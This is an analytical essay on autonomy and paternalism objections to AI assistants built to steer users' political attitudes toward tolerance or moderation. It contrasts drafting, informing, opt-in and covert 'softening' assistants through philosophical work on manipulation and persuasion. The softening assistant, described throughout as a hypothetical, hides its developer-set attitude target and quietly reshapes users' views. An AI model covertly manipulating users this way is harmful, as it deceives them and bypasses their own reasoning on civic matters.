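# Autonomy and paternalism objections to AI assistants that steer users' civic attitudes

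## What it means for an assistant to steer civic attitudes

Steering civic attitudes means designing or training an AI assistant to move its users' attitudes in a direction that someone else has chosen in advance. People ask assistants political questions and use them for political writing, and conversations with AI can shift political views. A developer could therefore build an assistant to make its users more tolerant of their opponents or more moderate in their opinions. Critics object that steering disrespects people's capacity to think for themselves, even when the aim is good. The objection draws on two older philosophical debates, about what autonomy requires and about when anyone may interfere with people for their own good.

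Suppose a user asks for help with an angry social media post about the other party's immigration policy. The user's notes call the policy a disgrace and its supporters fools or liars. The user's party does not matter. Four assistants might respond as follows.

- The drafting assistant writes the post, as angry as the user wanted it.
- The informing assistant writes the post too, and adds a short note on what the policy contains, what its supporters say for it and what its critics say against it.
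- The softening assistant has a developer who trained it to reduce hostility between the parties, and it does not mention this. Over this conversation and later ones it picks gentler words than the user's, brings up likeable supporters of the policy, and suggests that both sides may want much the same thing.
- The opt-in assistant has a depolarization mode, which is off. It tells the user that the mode exists and aims to lower hostility toward political opponents, and it writes the post as asked if the user leaves the mode alone.

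All four assistants may influence the user. The drafting assistant may deepen the user's anger by finding better words for it, and the informing assistant's note could change the user's mind about the policy. But only the developers of the softening and opt-in assistants have set an attitude target, a stated goal for how users' attitudes should change. The softening assistant's target applies to all users, while the opt-in assistant's applies only to those who turn the mode on.

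### Tolerance, warmth, moderation and openness

A civic attitude is a disposition toward fellow citizens, opponents or political disagreement. A developer who wanted to improve users' civic attitudes would have to decide which one to work on. People often conflate four attitudes that can change independently.

Tolerance is the willingness to let others hold and act on views that one objects to. John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, traced religious toleration in Europe to minorities who had no hope of becoming majorities and so had to ask those they could not convert for "permission to differ". A person can grant this permission and still feel contempt. For example, a user can think a policy's supporters are liars and still defend their right to publish, march and win elections. Mill also noticed that people accept the duty of toleration with unstated exceptions, such as tolerating dissent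 about church government but not about dogma. A developer who wants an assistant to make users more tolerant therefore has to specify which people and which views they should tolerate.

Warmth means liking and trust. The user might come to like the policy's supporters without changing any opinion about immigration. Warmth also doesn't require tolerance, since a person can feel warmly toward a neighbour and still want the neighbour's party banned.

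Moderate policy positions are a different sort of target because the assistant steers the user's opinion on a policy issue itself, such as immigration. What counts as moderate also shifts when a party changes its position.

Openness to reasons is the readiness to revise a view when someone offers a good reason and to keep it when nobody does. It does not imply any particular view of immigration, so a user who became more open and then read the bill might end up angrier than before.

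Political scientists draw part of this distinction when they separate affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, from issue polarization, which is the distance between people's positions on policy questions. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argued that a long dispute over whether the American public was polarized had confused the two. She held that partisan bias, activism and anger were growing because people's political identities had aligned, and that they could grow without issue positions moving apart to the same degree. Using a national sample and data from the 2016 American National Election Studies, Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, found that identifying as a liberal or a conservative can increase hostility independently of the policies a person favours.

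Scientific American reported that, in this research, conservatives were especially likely to feel cold toward liberals, even when their own positions on the issues were very liberal. A man who wants legal status for undocumented immigrants and higher taxes on the rich, but calls himself a conservative and cannot stand liberals, would show affective polarization with hardly any issue polarization. Two sisters who disagree about every clause of an immigration bill but look after each other's children would show the reverse.

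It is less certain how closely the two kinds of polarization are linked in general. The research behind the Scientific American article relied on surveys, so it could not show that dislike causes partisan conflict. Its list of issues was also incomplete, which may have made the link between positions and dislike look weaker than it is. The political scientist Morris Fiorina returned to the question in *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024). According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, which published the essay, he finds the affective account plausible but argues that scholars accepted it too quickly and left major research questions unaddressed. Even so, the two kinds are distinct enough that users learn little from the word "depolarization", which can mean a reduction in either, unless someone specifies which. The opt-in assistant's mode aims to reduce affective polarization, so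 a mode that promised to reduce hostility but moved users toward the centre on immigration would be a different product.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's own beliefs and choices by reasons one can recognise and assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, the ability to act without constraint. Autonomy concerns whether the desires, values and emotions behind an action are the person's own. The softening assistant barely limits the user's freedom, since the user can delete its draft and write anything else. If it wrongs the user, it probably does so by interfering with their autonomy.

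Theories of autonomy commonly require competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which concerns whether a person's motives are their own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account of authenticity, a person must wholeheartedly identify with the desire that moves them. Suppose an assistant spends a month selecting its wording to make a user less angry about a policy, and the user is then glad to be calmer. On an account like Frankfurt's, that gladness counts in the assistant's favour. Critics answer that whatever shaped the attitude may also have shaped the user's approval of it. Some philosophers therefore consider how the person came to hold the attitude. They could judge the user's calm differently if it had come from studying the policy.

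Paternalism means interfering with or influencing people for their own good, substituting someone else's judgment for theirs. The classic objection to it is Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may exercise power over competent adults against their will only to stop them from harming others. Their own good, physical or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant". Mill allowed reasoning with people, persuading them and even entreating them, so he would not object to the informing assistant. The softening assistant is harder to judge because it neither compels the user nor argues openly. The harm principle applies to compulsion, so it does not directly rule out quiet influence. But Mill counted the moral coercion of public opinion as compulsion, and he feared that social pressure to conform could reach deeper into a person's life than the law. A reader of Mill could extend that fear to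 a single assistant that gently pushes millions of users the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes a stricter definition. One party acts paternalistically toward another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because it believes the interference will do that person good. The softening assistant's user has not consented, because the user doesn't know about the steering. But if the developer wants fewer threats against politicians, or calmer elections, the steering is meant to benefit other people and is not paternalistic under this definition. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a nudge that is not paternalistic, in which someone nudges building managers to install lifts with braille buttons for the sake of blind passengers. If the developer instead thinks that hatred is bad for the user's character,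 the encyclopedia's term "moral paternalism" fits. A developer may well have both motives, and then the label fits only in part. Even if the developer is not acting paternalistically, the assistant may still fail to respect the user's autonomy.

Paternalism has soft and hard forms. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines the soft form as allowing interference only where the person's choice is not substantially voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge who cannot understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. In the immigration case, a soft paternalist could approve of an assistant that paused to say that the policy lacks the clause the user is furious about. If the user understood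 this and still wanted the post, the assistant would have to write it. Only a hard paternalist could defend softening the anger of a user who knows the facts and means what they say.

Epistemic paternalism applies the same idea to inquiry. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends it in *Epistemic Paternalism*, on the ground that more freedom to inquire as one pleases is not always better for the inquirer. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* sets out his three conditions: one party affects another's inquiry, does so without consultation or consent, and acts at least partly to make the other epistemically better off. Read literally, these conditions may also cover the informing assistant, if nobody asked for its note and the developer added it to correct users' beliefs. They cover the softening assistant only if the change it produces improves the user's beliefs.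 Greater openness to reasons might count as such an improvement, but greater warmth toward opponents would not, unless the user's coldness rested on false beliefs about them.

### Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

A nudge is a change in how options or information appear that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level nudges the customers. An assistant would nudge the user by showing a calm draft of the post above the angry one. The softening assistant resembles a nudge because it forbids nothing, but it differs in two ways. Thaler and Sunstein meant to help people toward goals they already hold, such as health or savings, and this user has never expressed a wish to be less hostile. The developer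 also wants to change the user's attitude after the conversation ends, as well as the choice of draft.

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence for them to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes an ideal case in which the person takes what they hear as reasons, the reasons support the choice, and the person acts because of them. An assistant that quoted the relevant clause and pointed out that the draft misdescribed it would be using rational persuasion. The user could check the clause, dispute its importance or answer back. Rational persuasion and steering can overlap, since a developer might set an attitude target and train the assistant to pursue it with sound arguments alone. Any remaining objection would then have to concern the aim rather than the method.

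Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning, for example by deception or selective evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts it with rational persuasion and coercion, and groups most theories of it by what the manipulator does. On some theories, the manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The softening assistant meets that definition if the user has no easy way to learn about its training. Other theories treat manipulation as trickery that leaves a person with a false belief, an unfitting emotion or, in Robert Noggle's version, too much attention on something of little relevance. An assistant could mislead in this way without saying anything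 false if it kept returning to one kindly supporter of the policy while the user was asking about the policy's effects. Still other theories focus on pressure, such as nagging, guilt trips or an assistant's repeated expressions of disappointment at the user's tone.

None of these theories covers every case. People usually notice a guilt trip, so manipulation need not be hidden, and graphic pictures of the harms of smoking appeal to emotion without seeming manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, choosing which information to present can also be manipulative, so the informing assistant may still manipulate users even with a balanced note.

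Intuitions about such cases may also follow party lines. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, described in the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism, people on the left supported nudges when the examples reflected a liberal agenda and opposed them when the examples reflected a conservative one, while people on the right did the opposite. Anyone who finds the softening assistant harmless or sinister can test that reaction by imagining that the user belongs to the other party.

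### Where steering enters an assistant

The same softened reply to the immigration post could have several origins, one of which is the training objective. Developers train a model by making replies that score well on some measure more likely. If that measure includes how warmly users feel toward the other party after a conversation, the objective contains an attitude target. The resulting tendency is spread throughout the model, so nobody can find it in a particular line of code.

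The system prompt is a set of instructions that the assistant receives before the conversation starts, often without the user seeing them. It might tell the assistant to stress the good intentions of both political parties. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can write such a prompt, so the company that steers users doesn't have to be the one that trained the model. A prompt is also far easier to publish or withdraw than a trained tendency.

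Steering can also be a default setting, such as a conciliatory tone that stays on until the user turns it off. Users can turn it off, but people tend to keep defaults, which is why more employees save when their employers enrol them in pension plans automatically. A separate opt-in feature, such as the depolarization mode, leaves more of the choice to users because it stays off until they have been told what it does and turn it on.

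Developers' written rules for political topics can apply at any of these points. An assistant may also calm its users without anyone intending it, for instance because the people who rated its replies in training preferred gentle ones. This influence isn't steering, at least until the developer notices the effect and chooses to keep it.

### The four positions

Opponents of steering hold that it disrespects users' rational agency, even when its aim is good, because it treats their attitudes as things to adjust rather than judgments that deserve an answer. Defenders hold that tolerance and restraint matter so much to democratic life that developers may deliberately build assistants to encourage them. Supporters of opt-in features hold that developers may steer only users who understand the influence and ask for it. Advocates of informing hold that an assistant should offer accurate information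 and treat opposing political requests and views equally well, without trying to steer users toward any particular attitude.

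## The case that steering disrespects users' rational agency

At least three arguments support the charge that steering disrespects users, though opponents often speak of it as a single charge. A design can escape one argument and still face the others. The paternalism objection concerns the developer's low opinion of users' judgment. The manipulation objection concerns how the influence works on a user's mind. The civic objection concerns power. Citizens' attitudes authorise and restrain the people who govern them, so whoever steers those attitudes takes over a judgment that belongs to citizens.

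### The paternalism objection

According to this argument, anyone who overrides a competent adult's judgment because they trust their own more insults that adult, and a developer who steers users for their own good does this.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong stated the first premise precisely in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). His definition of paternalism, quoted in Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, has two conditions. One person tries to improve another's welfare, interests or values in a situation the other faces, and does so because of a negative judgment about the other's ability to handle that situation well, even with the relevant information. Quong has in mind judgments about people's practical reasoning, willpower and management of their emotions. Telling someone a fact they blamelessly lack implies no such judgment.

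The informing assistant's developer could therefore add a note on the immigration policy simply because few people have time to read a bill. The softening assistant's developer expects that users who knew all about the policy and its supporters would still be angrier than is good for them. That expectation falls under Quong's second condition. He thinks acting on such a judgment wrongs people because it treats adults as if they lacked, at least for a while, the capacity to plan and pursue their own idea of a good life. It also implies that they rank below the person judging them.

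Seana Shiffrin's account is broader. She thinks people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's because they assume theirs is better, whether the matter is that person's interests or anything else legitimately under that person's control. In one of her examples, a man is asking a question at a conference when another participant interrupts and makes his point more eloquently. He can resent this even if the other participant cares only about the quality of the discussion. The softening assistant does something similar when it replaces the user's words with gentler ones.

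On this account, steering can be disrespectful even when the user shares its goal. Shiffrin thinks it is paternalistic to take and hide someone's cigarettes without permission, even if they have said they want to stop smoking, because the person hiding them trusts the smoker's judgment but not their will. By the same reasoning, if a user once remarked that politics makes them too angry, a developer who took that as permission to steer them without asking would be acting paternalistically.

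The developer might reply that the low opinion is accurate, since people do misjudge their opponents. An example in LSE's *Identity Threat* suggests an answer. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, so she takes part in the choice. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide a decision that mainly concerns Ursula. Similarly, being right about users' judgment would not be enough to justify steering them. It may still count for something, though. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi locates the wrong of paternalism in this substitution of one person's judgment for another's, but considers it a powerful but not decisive objection to a policy.

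The example works because Ursula's education mainly concerns Ursula. A user's attitude toward the other party concerns other people as well.

### When the benefit goes to other people

Much of the benefit of tolerance goes to the people whom the user tolerates. Steering users for those people's sake meets neither Quong's first condition nor the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of paternalism.

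On Shiffrin's account, steering can count as paternalistic even when it is meant to benefit someone other than the user. She imagines a park ranger who stops a climber from attempting a difficult route in order to spare the climber's spouse from grief, and she considers the ranger paternalistic. Begon reports that few philosophers share this intuition. She also points out that Shiffrin never explains how to tell what falls within a person's own authority, which critics of steering would need to know. A user's feelings about the other party are plausibly the user's own business, but how the user treats that party's members is partly the members' business too.

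Even if the critics give up the label, they can still complain that the developer uses the user as a means to a civic result. An assistant could encourage a milder post by telling the user that an official named in the draft has received threats, and asking whether to leave the name out. The user could then weigh the official's safety as a reason and decide whether to act on it. The softening assistant also produces a milder post, but its user never faces that question. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes this treatment using P. F. Strawson's term "objective attitude", which means seeing people as things to manage instead of people to reason with.

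The objection that steering disrespects users' rational agency can apply even if the developer doesn't think badly of anyone's judgment. The developer may believe that the user reasons well but cares too little about calm elections. The objection also allows developers to do a good deal for the sake of others. For example, an assistant that declines to write a threat protects the person threatened without steering the user's attitude.

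### The manipulation objection

The premises of this argument concern the method of steering. They are that influence which bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning wrongs that person even when the outcome is good, and that steering relies on such influence. A month of carefully chosen gentle wording seems to be an example, since the user never considers the wording as a reason for anything.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as leading people into mistakes, so on his account, whether softening a user's anger is manipulative depends on whether the anger was fitting. Calming a user who is furious about a clause that the policy doesn't contain removes a mistake, but calming a user who is right about how bad the policy is may create one. A developer with one target for all users will do both, and measuring a drop in hostility would not show how often each had happened. If manipulation is instead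 whatever bypasses reasoning, both users have a complaint, so opponents of steering have to say which account they rely on.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) suggests what that harm could be. It argues that social media algorithms often make people act on things that aren't reasons, and that they invite them to act for reasons cut off from their wider commitments and plans. A user whom the softening assistant had calmed could have both problems. If a friend asked why they now disliked the policy's supporters less, the user might be unable to point to anything they had learned or anything they valued.

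But indirect influence can also supply reasons. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) gives the example of a video about factory farming with hardly any stated argument. Viewers who turn against factory farming because of what they saw are responding rationally. Likewise, a user who believed that all supporters of the immigration policy were liars could get evidence against that belief from hearing about one honest supporter. The manipulation objection also doesn't apply to an assistant that steers users only by sound argument.

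### The civic objection

The argument's first premise is that in a democracy, citizens' opinions of their government and of one another help decide who wins office and how far officials can go before people protest, stop donating or switch sides. The second is that these opinions can authorise and restrain officials only if citizens form them for themselves, because officials would otherwise answer to whoever sets the opinions. A developer who steers civic attitudes partly sets these opinions, and so takes over some of the citizens' authority.

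Suppose the immigration policy is bad, and a million of its angry opponents use the softening assistant. Each becomes a little calmer and perhaps happier. Fewer write to their representatives, and the policy lasts longer than it would have. This could happen even if nobody insulted or tricked them, and those harmed would include some people who had never used the assistant. The developer may have wanted only to reduce threats. But the anger that leads some people to make threats leads many more to vote, and a measure of users' hostility can't distinguish anger that will lead to threats from anger that will lead to voting.

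Campaigns, churches and newspapers all try to change civic attitudes, and defenders of steering can point out that few people think this usurps anyone's authority. But those organisations have rivals, and their audiences usually know that they take sides. A user who asks an assistant for help with a draft doesn't expect it to try to change their civic attitudes.

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that ordinary political persuasion is disrespectful unless something removes or outweighs the disrespect. If he is right, the charge of disrespect doesn't apply only to AI steering. He assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to family and friends, and that they or the people around them see those beliefs as proof of good judgment. He argues that persuaders are insensitive if they ignore these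 personal reasons, uncivil if they bring them up by telling people that they only hold a belief because their friends do, and manipulative if they use them without saying so. Marshall draws partly on Dan Kahan's research on how group loyalty affects the way people assess evidence. He cites a recent high-powered replication that found a robust effect of this kind, but he also urges caution because of the social sciences' record of failed replications.

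The softening assistant takes the quiet route when it brings up likeable supporters and lets the user warm to them without admitting a mistake. But a doorstep canvasser faces the same three options, and Marshall, who describes himself as pro-persuasion, thinks persuasion can be justified despite the disrespect, though the persuader sometimes still owes an apology. His argument therefore can't show that steering is worse than canvassing. The civic objection adds that one developer can reach many citizens, who may know little about the steering. That objection would lose much of its force if the effects on attitudes turned out to be tiny, or if rival assistants pushed in opposite directions.

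### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Open argument seems to be the respectful alternative to steering. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, describes this as a common view among philosophers who write about paternalism, and Shiffrin holds it. In one of her examples, someone thinks a friend should learn carpentry without help. She says that flatly refusing to help is paternalistic, but explaining the reasons and persuading the friend to work alone is not.

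Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can also be paternalistic. In his main example, as Galley retells it, Claire has just received offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, and has a month to decide. Her father, Peter, doesn't trust her to think it through and believes philosophy would be a serious mistake. That evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about both professions. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his mind.

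Tsai thinks Peter treats Claire paternalistically even if he has told her nothing false and she can weigh everything he shows her. Peter meets three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient for paternalism: he distrusts her capacity to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her own good, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently before making the decision her own.

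Now suppose a developer trains an assistant to argue users out of their hostility toward the other party, openly and accurately. After writing the immigration post, this assistant adds three paragraphs on why the policy's supporters deserve more credit.

Any distrust here is the developer's, and it is present if the developer chose the target because it believed users would otherwise think badly about their opponents and be worse off for it. Begon notes that Tsai, unlike Shiffrin, ties the distrust to the person's own good, so a developer who cared only about public order would not meet the condition. Neither would a developer who merely thought users were short of time. Galley points out that everyone depends on others for knowledge, and that nobody would try to persuade a person whose view on the matter they trusted completely.

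Three unrequested paragraphs after every angry post would probably convey distrust, because they suggest that the user hasn't considered the other side. Phrasing can reduce this. According to Galley, Tsai accepts that hedges and prefaces can show that the decision belongs to the listener. The softening assistant conveys no such message as long as the user doesn't know about its training. Secrecy need not make steering more respectful, though, because Tsai presents his conditions as sufficient, so a design that fails one of them may still be wrong for other reasons. A user who later learned of the training target would also receive that message of distrust then, about every past conversation.

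Intrusion depends on what the user asked for and when. Someone who asks for the best case for the policy has invited the arguments, unlike someone who asks for a draft. If the person who wants a draft is still working out what they think, the assistant presents its case before they have had time to build their own. They can skip those paragraphs, just as Claire could put the statistics in a drawer, so the intrusion is mild in any one conversation, but it grows if the assistant includes them every time.

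Galley doubts that these conditions are enough to identify a wrong, because each comes in degrees and Peter is a bad case on all of them. He puts much of the blame on Peter's refusal to let Claire persuade him in return. An assistant with an attitude target has a version of this fault. It may concede a point and rewrite its paragraphs, but nothing the user says in the conversation will change the target. The developer chose the target beforehand and is not there to hear the user's objection.

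People sometimes accept interference from friends that they would resent from strangers. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai attributes this to friends' shared history, mutual understanding, joint projects and reciprocal trust. An assistant with a long memory may store a lot of information about a user, but the user knows little about the developer, who takes no comparable risk. Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that intimacy makes paternalism less wrong, even between friends. On either view, a developer can't appeal to intimacy to justify steering users.

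### Other accounts of what goes wrong

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable paternalism, but disagrees about why. He takes Tsai to object that it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas he objects that it goes against the person's will. On Davis's view, an assistant that adds paragraphs of argument to a draft wrongs a user who told it to stick to the draft, however tactful the paragraphs are. The same paragraphs would be harmless to a user who enjoys a good argument, whatever the developer thinks of that user's judgment. Most users will have said nothing either way, so Davis's view needs an account of what a person's will is when nobody has asked.

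Fleisje analyses a hospital conversation in which a patient gives in without changing his mind. He needed a kidney stone operation and wanted to be put fully to sleep because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block. The doctor asked about his fears and gave good medical reasons for the spinal block. When he still preferred the alternative, she argued again until he hesitantly consented. Fleisje says the doctor persuaded him without convincing him, since convincing would have changed what he wanted. She considers such persuasion paternalistic because it dismisses the patient's preference and may leave him with a treatment he doesn't want, not because the doctor feels superior. Similarly, a user might post a milder draft because the assistant has suggested it three times, yet still think the policy's supporters are liars. That user has given in as the patient did, and the developer hasn't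 produced the attitude it was aiming for.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, is more protective of rational persuasion. He argues that if it is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. But he thinks Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion and so can't discredit that ideal. Both philosophers can find fault with Peter, but they would give a developer different advice. On Bondy's view, better persuasion might solve the problem, while on Tsai's, even an excellent argument can insult the listener if it is motivated by distrust.

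Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas agree with Tsai on this point in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), and they identify further wrongs. Under their strict definition, which McKenna quotes, one person rationally persuades another if the persuader brings about an attitude only by giving reasons for it, the other person adopts the attitude because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. They argue that persuasion can meet this definition and still be wrong, for instance because it misleads people or treats them as less than equals.

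Rational persuasion can also be wrong because the persuader has no standing to offer it. One example from the literature is a woman who has just discovered that she is pregnant and hasn't yet thought about what to do. An acquaintance who presses her toward one choice oversteps, even with excellent reasons. A developer with views on how users should feel about their neighbours may overstep in the same way. Another example from the literature is a politician who tells each audience only the true reasons that will win its votes. An assistant could similarly choose the sound arguments most likely to move each user, and do so for millions of people.

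### Refusing to persuade out of distrust

Galley argues that holding back from persuasion can itself be paternalistic, which gives developers a reason not to conclude from the arguments above that an assistant should never try to persuade anyone. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and meets Rebecca, who is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence ready but keeps it to himself because he considers her incapable of weighing it.

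Galley thinks this treats Rebecca paternalistically because David distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons, so he doesn't try to persuade her, and he assumes that he is the better judge of her competence. He should instead have attributed her belief to an error that she could correct if he gave her the right reasons.

A product team might, like David, decide that its assistant won't argue with angry partisans because it thinks they are beyond argument. On Galley's view, that would insult them. But he objects only to silence that comes from distrust. His argument doesn't apply if the team keeps quiet because users asked for drafts, or because it thinks that citizens' opinions of one another are none of its business.

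The argument also does not support an assistant that softens its message. Galley considers two gentler alternatives to arguing with people: "pandering", which appeals to what the listener already values, and "friendliness", which shows sympathy for the listener's position to make them less defensive. He thinks both presuppose some distrust of the listener's judgment, though perhaps less than silence does. His criticism of pandering seems harsh, since showing people what follows from their own values is a common way to argue. His criticism of friendliness is more convincing when the speaker has a hidden purpose.

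The label "paternalist" is open to dispute here too. David does nothing to Rebecca, and his silence isn't meant for her good. Galley has to rely on Shiffrin's broad account to call him a paternalist. Readers who thought the park ranger wasn't a paternalist will probably say the same of David, though they may still think he is arrogant.

### Who does the disrespecting

The paternalism objection applies only if someone has a low opinion of the user. A language model may not have opinions about anyone's competence, and if it has none, it can't insult users in this way. But critics can direct the complaint at the developer, because people there chose the target attitude and decided that users needed it. A form letter can be condescending in the same way, and its readers know to blame the office that sent it. With an assistant, it may be harder to tell who is responsible, since more than one company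 may have shaped it.

If an assistant calms its users by accident, nobody has judged them, though they may still feel patronised. Tsai distinguishes that feeling from the wrong itself, which consists in someone treating a person as incompetent. The wrong can also occur without the feeling, since a user may enjoy talking to the softening assistant while its developer thinks users can't manage their own anger.

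The other objections depend less on anyone's opinion of the user. Mitchell and Douglas limit their definition to persuaders with intentions and leave open whether software can wrongfully influence people by itself. If manipulation just means getting around someone's reasoning, an assistant might manipulate users without anyone intending it. The civic objection concerns the power to set citizens' attitudes, which a developer can have even if it thinks highly of every user.

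### Whether a policy for everyone insults anyone

A developer could reply that the target applies to all users and singles out none. Tsai gives this reply some support. He thinks that the sense of insult is central when friends or relatives interfere, but that people object to paternalistic laws mainly because the laws limit their choices. An official saying that Americans need to save more money is less insulting than your spouse saying that you do. Tsai allows exceptions, such as a rule against spending food stamps on unhealthy food, which expresses a condescending view of how poor people run their lives.

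Turner's *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) makes a stronger case for general policies. Quong holds that such policies can disrespect people by ignoring the differences between them. Turner replies that ignoring these differences is more respectful, partly because it reduces the risk of stigma. He also denies that the state lowers anyone's moral status when it acts on a justified judgment about their capacities. He worries instead that policymakers may feel contempt for the people their policies cover. Governments that claim to do better for citizens must reassure them that they don't secretly consider themselves superior.

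This defence would suit an assistant that worked like a law. The softening assistant resembles a law in that a single target governs every conversation, but it responds to a user's own draft in a private exchange, which is closer to the spouse's remark than to the official's. It also intervenes most with users whose language it classes as hostile. If most of them came from one party or region, the policy would begin to resemble the rule about food stamps. And a developer who keeps the target secret can't give users the reassurance that Turner asks of governments.

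The civic objection is stronger when a developer applies the target to all users instead of one, because the government then faces less anger than it otherwise would.

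## The case for steering toward tolerance and moderation

Defenders of steering can accept much of what opponents say about respect and still think it is permissible for developers to steer users. They can argue that influence on users is unavoidable, that intolerance harms people other than the user, that democratic states already promote civic virtue, and that people sometimes reason better when someone else controls what they see. These arguments support different kinds of steering, and several of them justify much less steering than the softening assistant engages in.

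### Influence is unavoidable

An assistant has to answer in some tone, put some facts first and leave most out. Any of these choices may change the user's attitudes. If developers can't avoid influencing users, the argument goes, then influencing them can't be wrong, and developers may as well choose the influence that leaves users more tolerant.

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, makes this argument for nudges in general. She starts with Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, whose manager must put the food in some order. The manager could try to reproduce what customers would have chosen on their own, but if the order affects what people choose, there may be no such choice to reproduce.

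Lichtenberg thinks the same is true of information. Her example comes from the legal scholar William Simon, who once defended Mrs Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. He gave her the arguments for a plea deal, then the arguments against it, and finished by saying that the deal "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then went through the same considerations with her, but put the disadvantages of a trial last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail and left out the remark about justice. She accepted the deal.

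Lichtenberg concludes that nudging is legitimate because it is inevitable, and nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that someone who deliberately shapes another person's choice imposes their will on that person, while someone who influences it by accident does not. Lichtenberg replies that "imposition" is a loaded word for something people can ignore, that imposing on people is sometimes justified, and that some deliberate influence may not be bad. She adds that if public bodies refuse to nudge, companies will still put soft drinks and snack cakes at the front of the vending machine.

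A developer that doesn't try to steer its users' attitudes may still change them, perhaps for the worse. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, considers whether ordinary use of AI might moderate people's views or whether assistants might mirror those views and make them more extreme. According to the proposal, no long-running study of real-world use has adequately tested either prediction.

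Even so, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not show that developers may aim to make users less hostile. They can still avoid choosing a design for that purpose. History teachers can't help influencing their pupils' politics, but few people would conclude that they may try to make pupils vote for a particular party. The same reasoning would also permit a developer to steer users toward supporting the immigration policy. Unavoidability therefore answers only the objection that all influence is wrong, and the aim of reducing hostility still needs its own justification.

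Lichtenberg defends a cafeteria manager who puts the salad first on the grounds that customers who want fries also want to live long and healthy lives, so the manager is helping them toward something most of them want. A user writing an angry post may also want to get on with the neighbours. But many partisans think their opponents deserve contempt, so a developer who steers users toward tolerance and moderation has much less reason to assume that they share its goal.

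Developers can also have an assistant ask users what they want instead of setting a default. Lichtenberg reports an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. The default made a large difference, but the researchers could avoid setting one by making people choose, and 79% then chose to donate. An assistant could likewise ask the user how angry a post should sound.

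The argument does support a modest permission. If two designs serve a request equally well, a developer may choose the one known to leave users less hostile, since it would be odd to require a random choice. But the softening assistant goes beyond this permission, because it picks gentler words than the user wanted.

### Intolerance harms other people

Mill's harm principle allows society to compel people in order to protect others, and steering is usually milder than compulsion. Defenders can argue that if the state may imprison someone for threatening an official, a developer may make that person a little less likely to want to make the threat. The official didn't agree to bear that risk, and a neighbour who loses a job because of the party they support didn't agree to bear theirs. This argument avoids much of the paternalism objection, because the developer is acting for other people's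 sake.

Opponents can reply that hostility isn't harm. Most people who despise the other party will never threaten anybody, yet the developer would steer all of them because of what a few might do. The example of speed limits weakens this reply, since they also restrict careful drivers. But there is good reason to think speed limits prevent deaths, and the third-party argument needs similar evidence that reducing hostility protects anyone.

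Much of the evidence from the United States is discouraging. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested whether exercises that reduce dislike of the other party also make people more committed to democracy. Scientific American reported that the study had 8,385 participants and that the exercises included thinking about a friend from the other party and correcting exaggerated beliefs about rivals' views. The exercises reduced affective polarization but not support for undemocratic candidates, willingness to sacrifice democratic principles or support for political violence.

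Broockman, Kalla and Westwood reached a similar conclusion in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, which reports five experiments with 12,341 participants. They changed participants' feelings by the equivalent of three decades of polarization, then looked for political consequences, such as changes in how participants reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress. They found changes only in answers to general questions about interpersonal attitudes.

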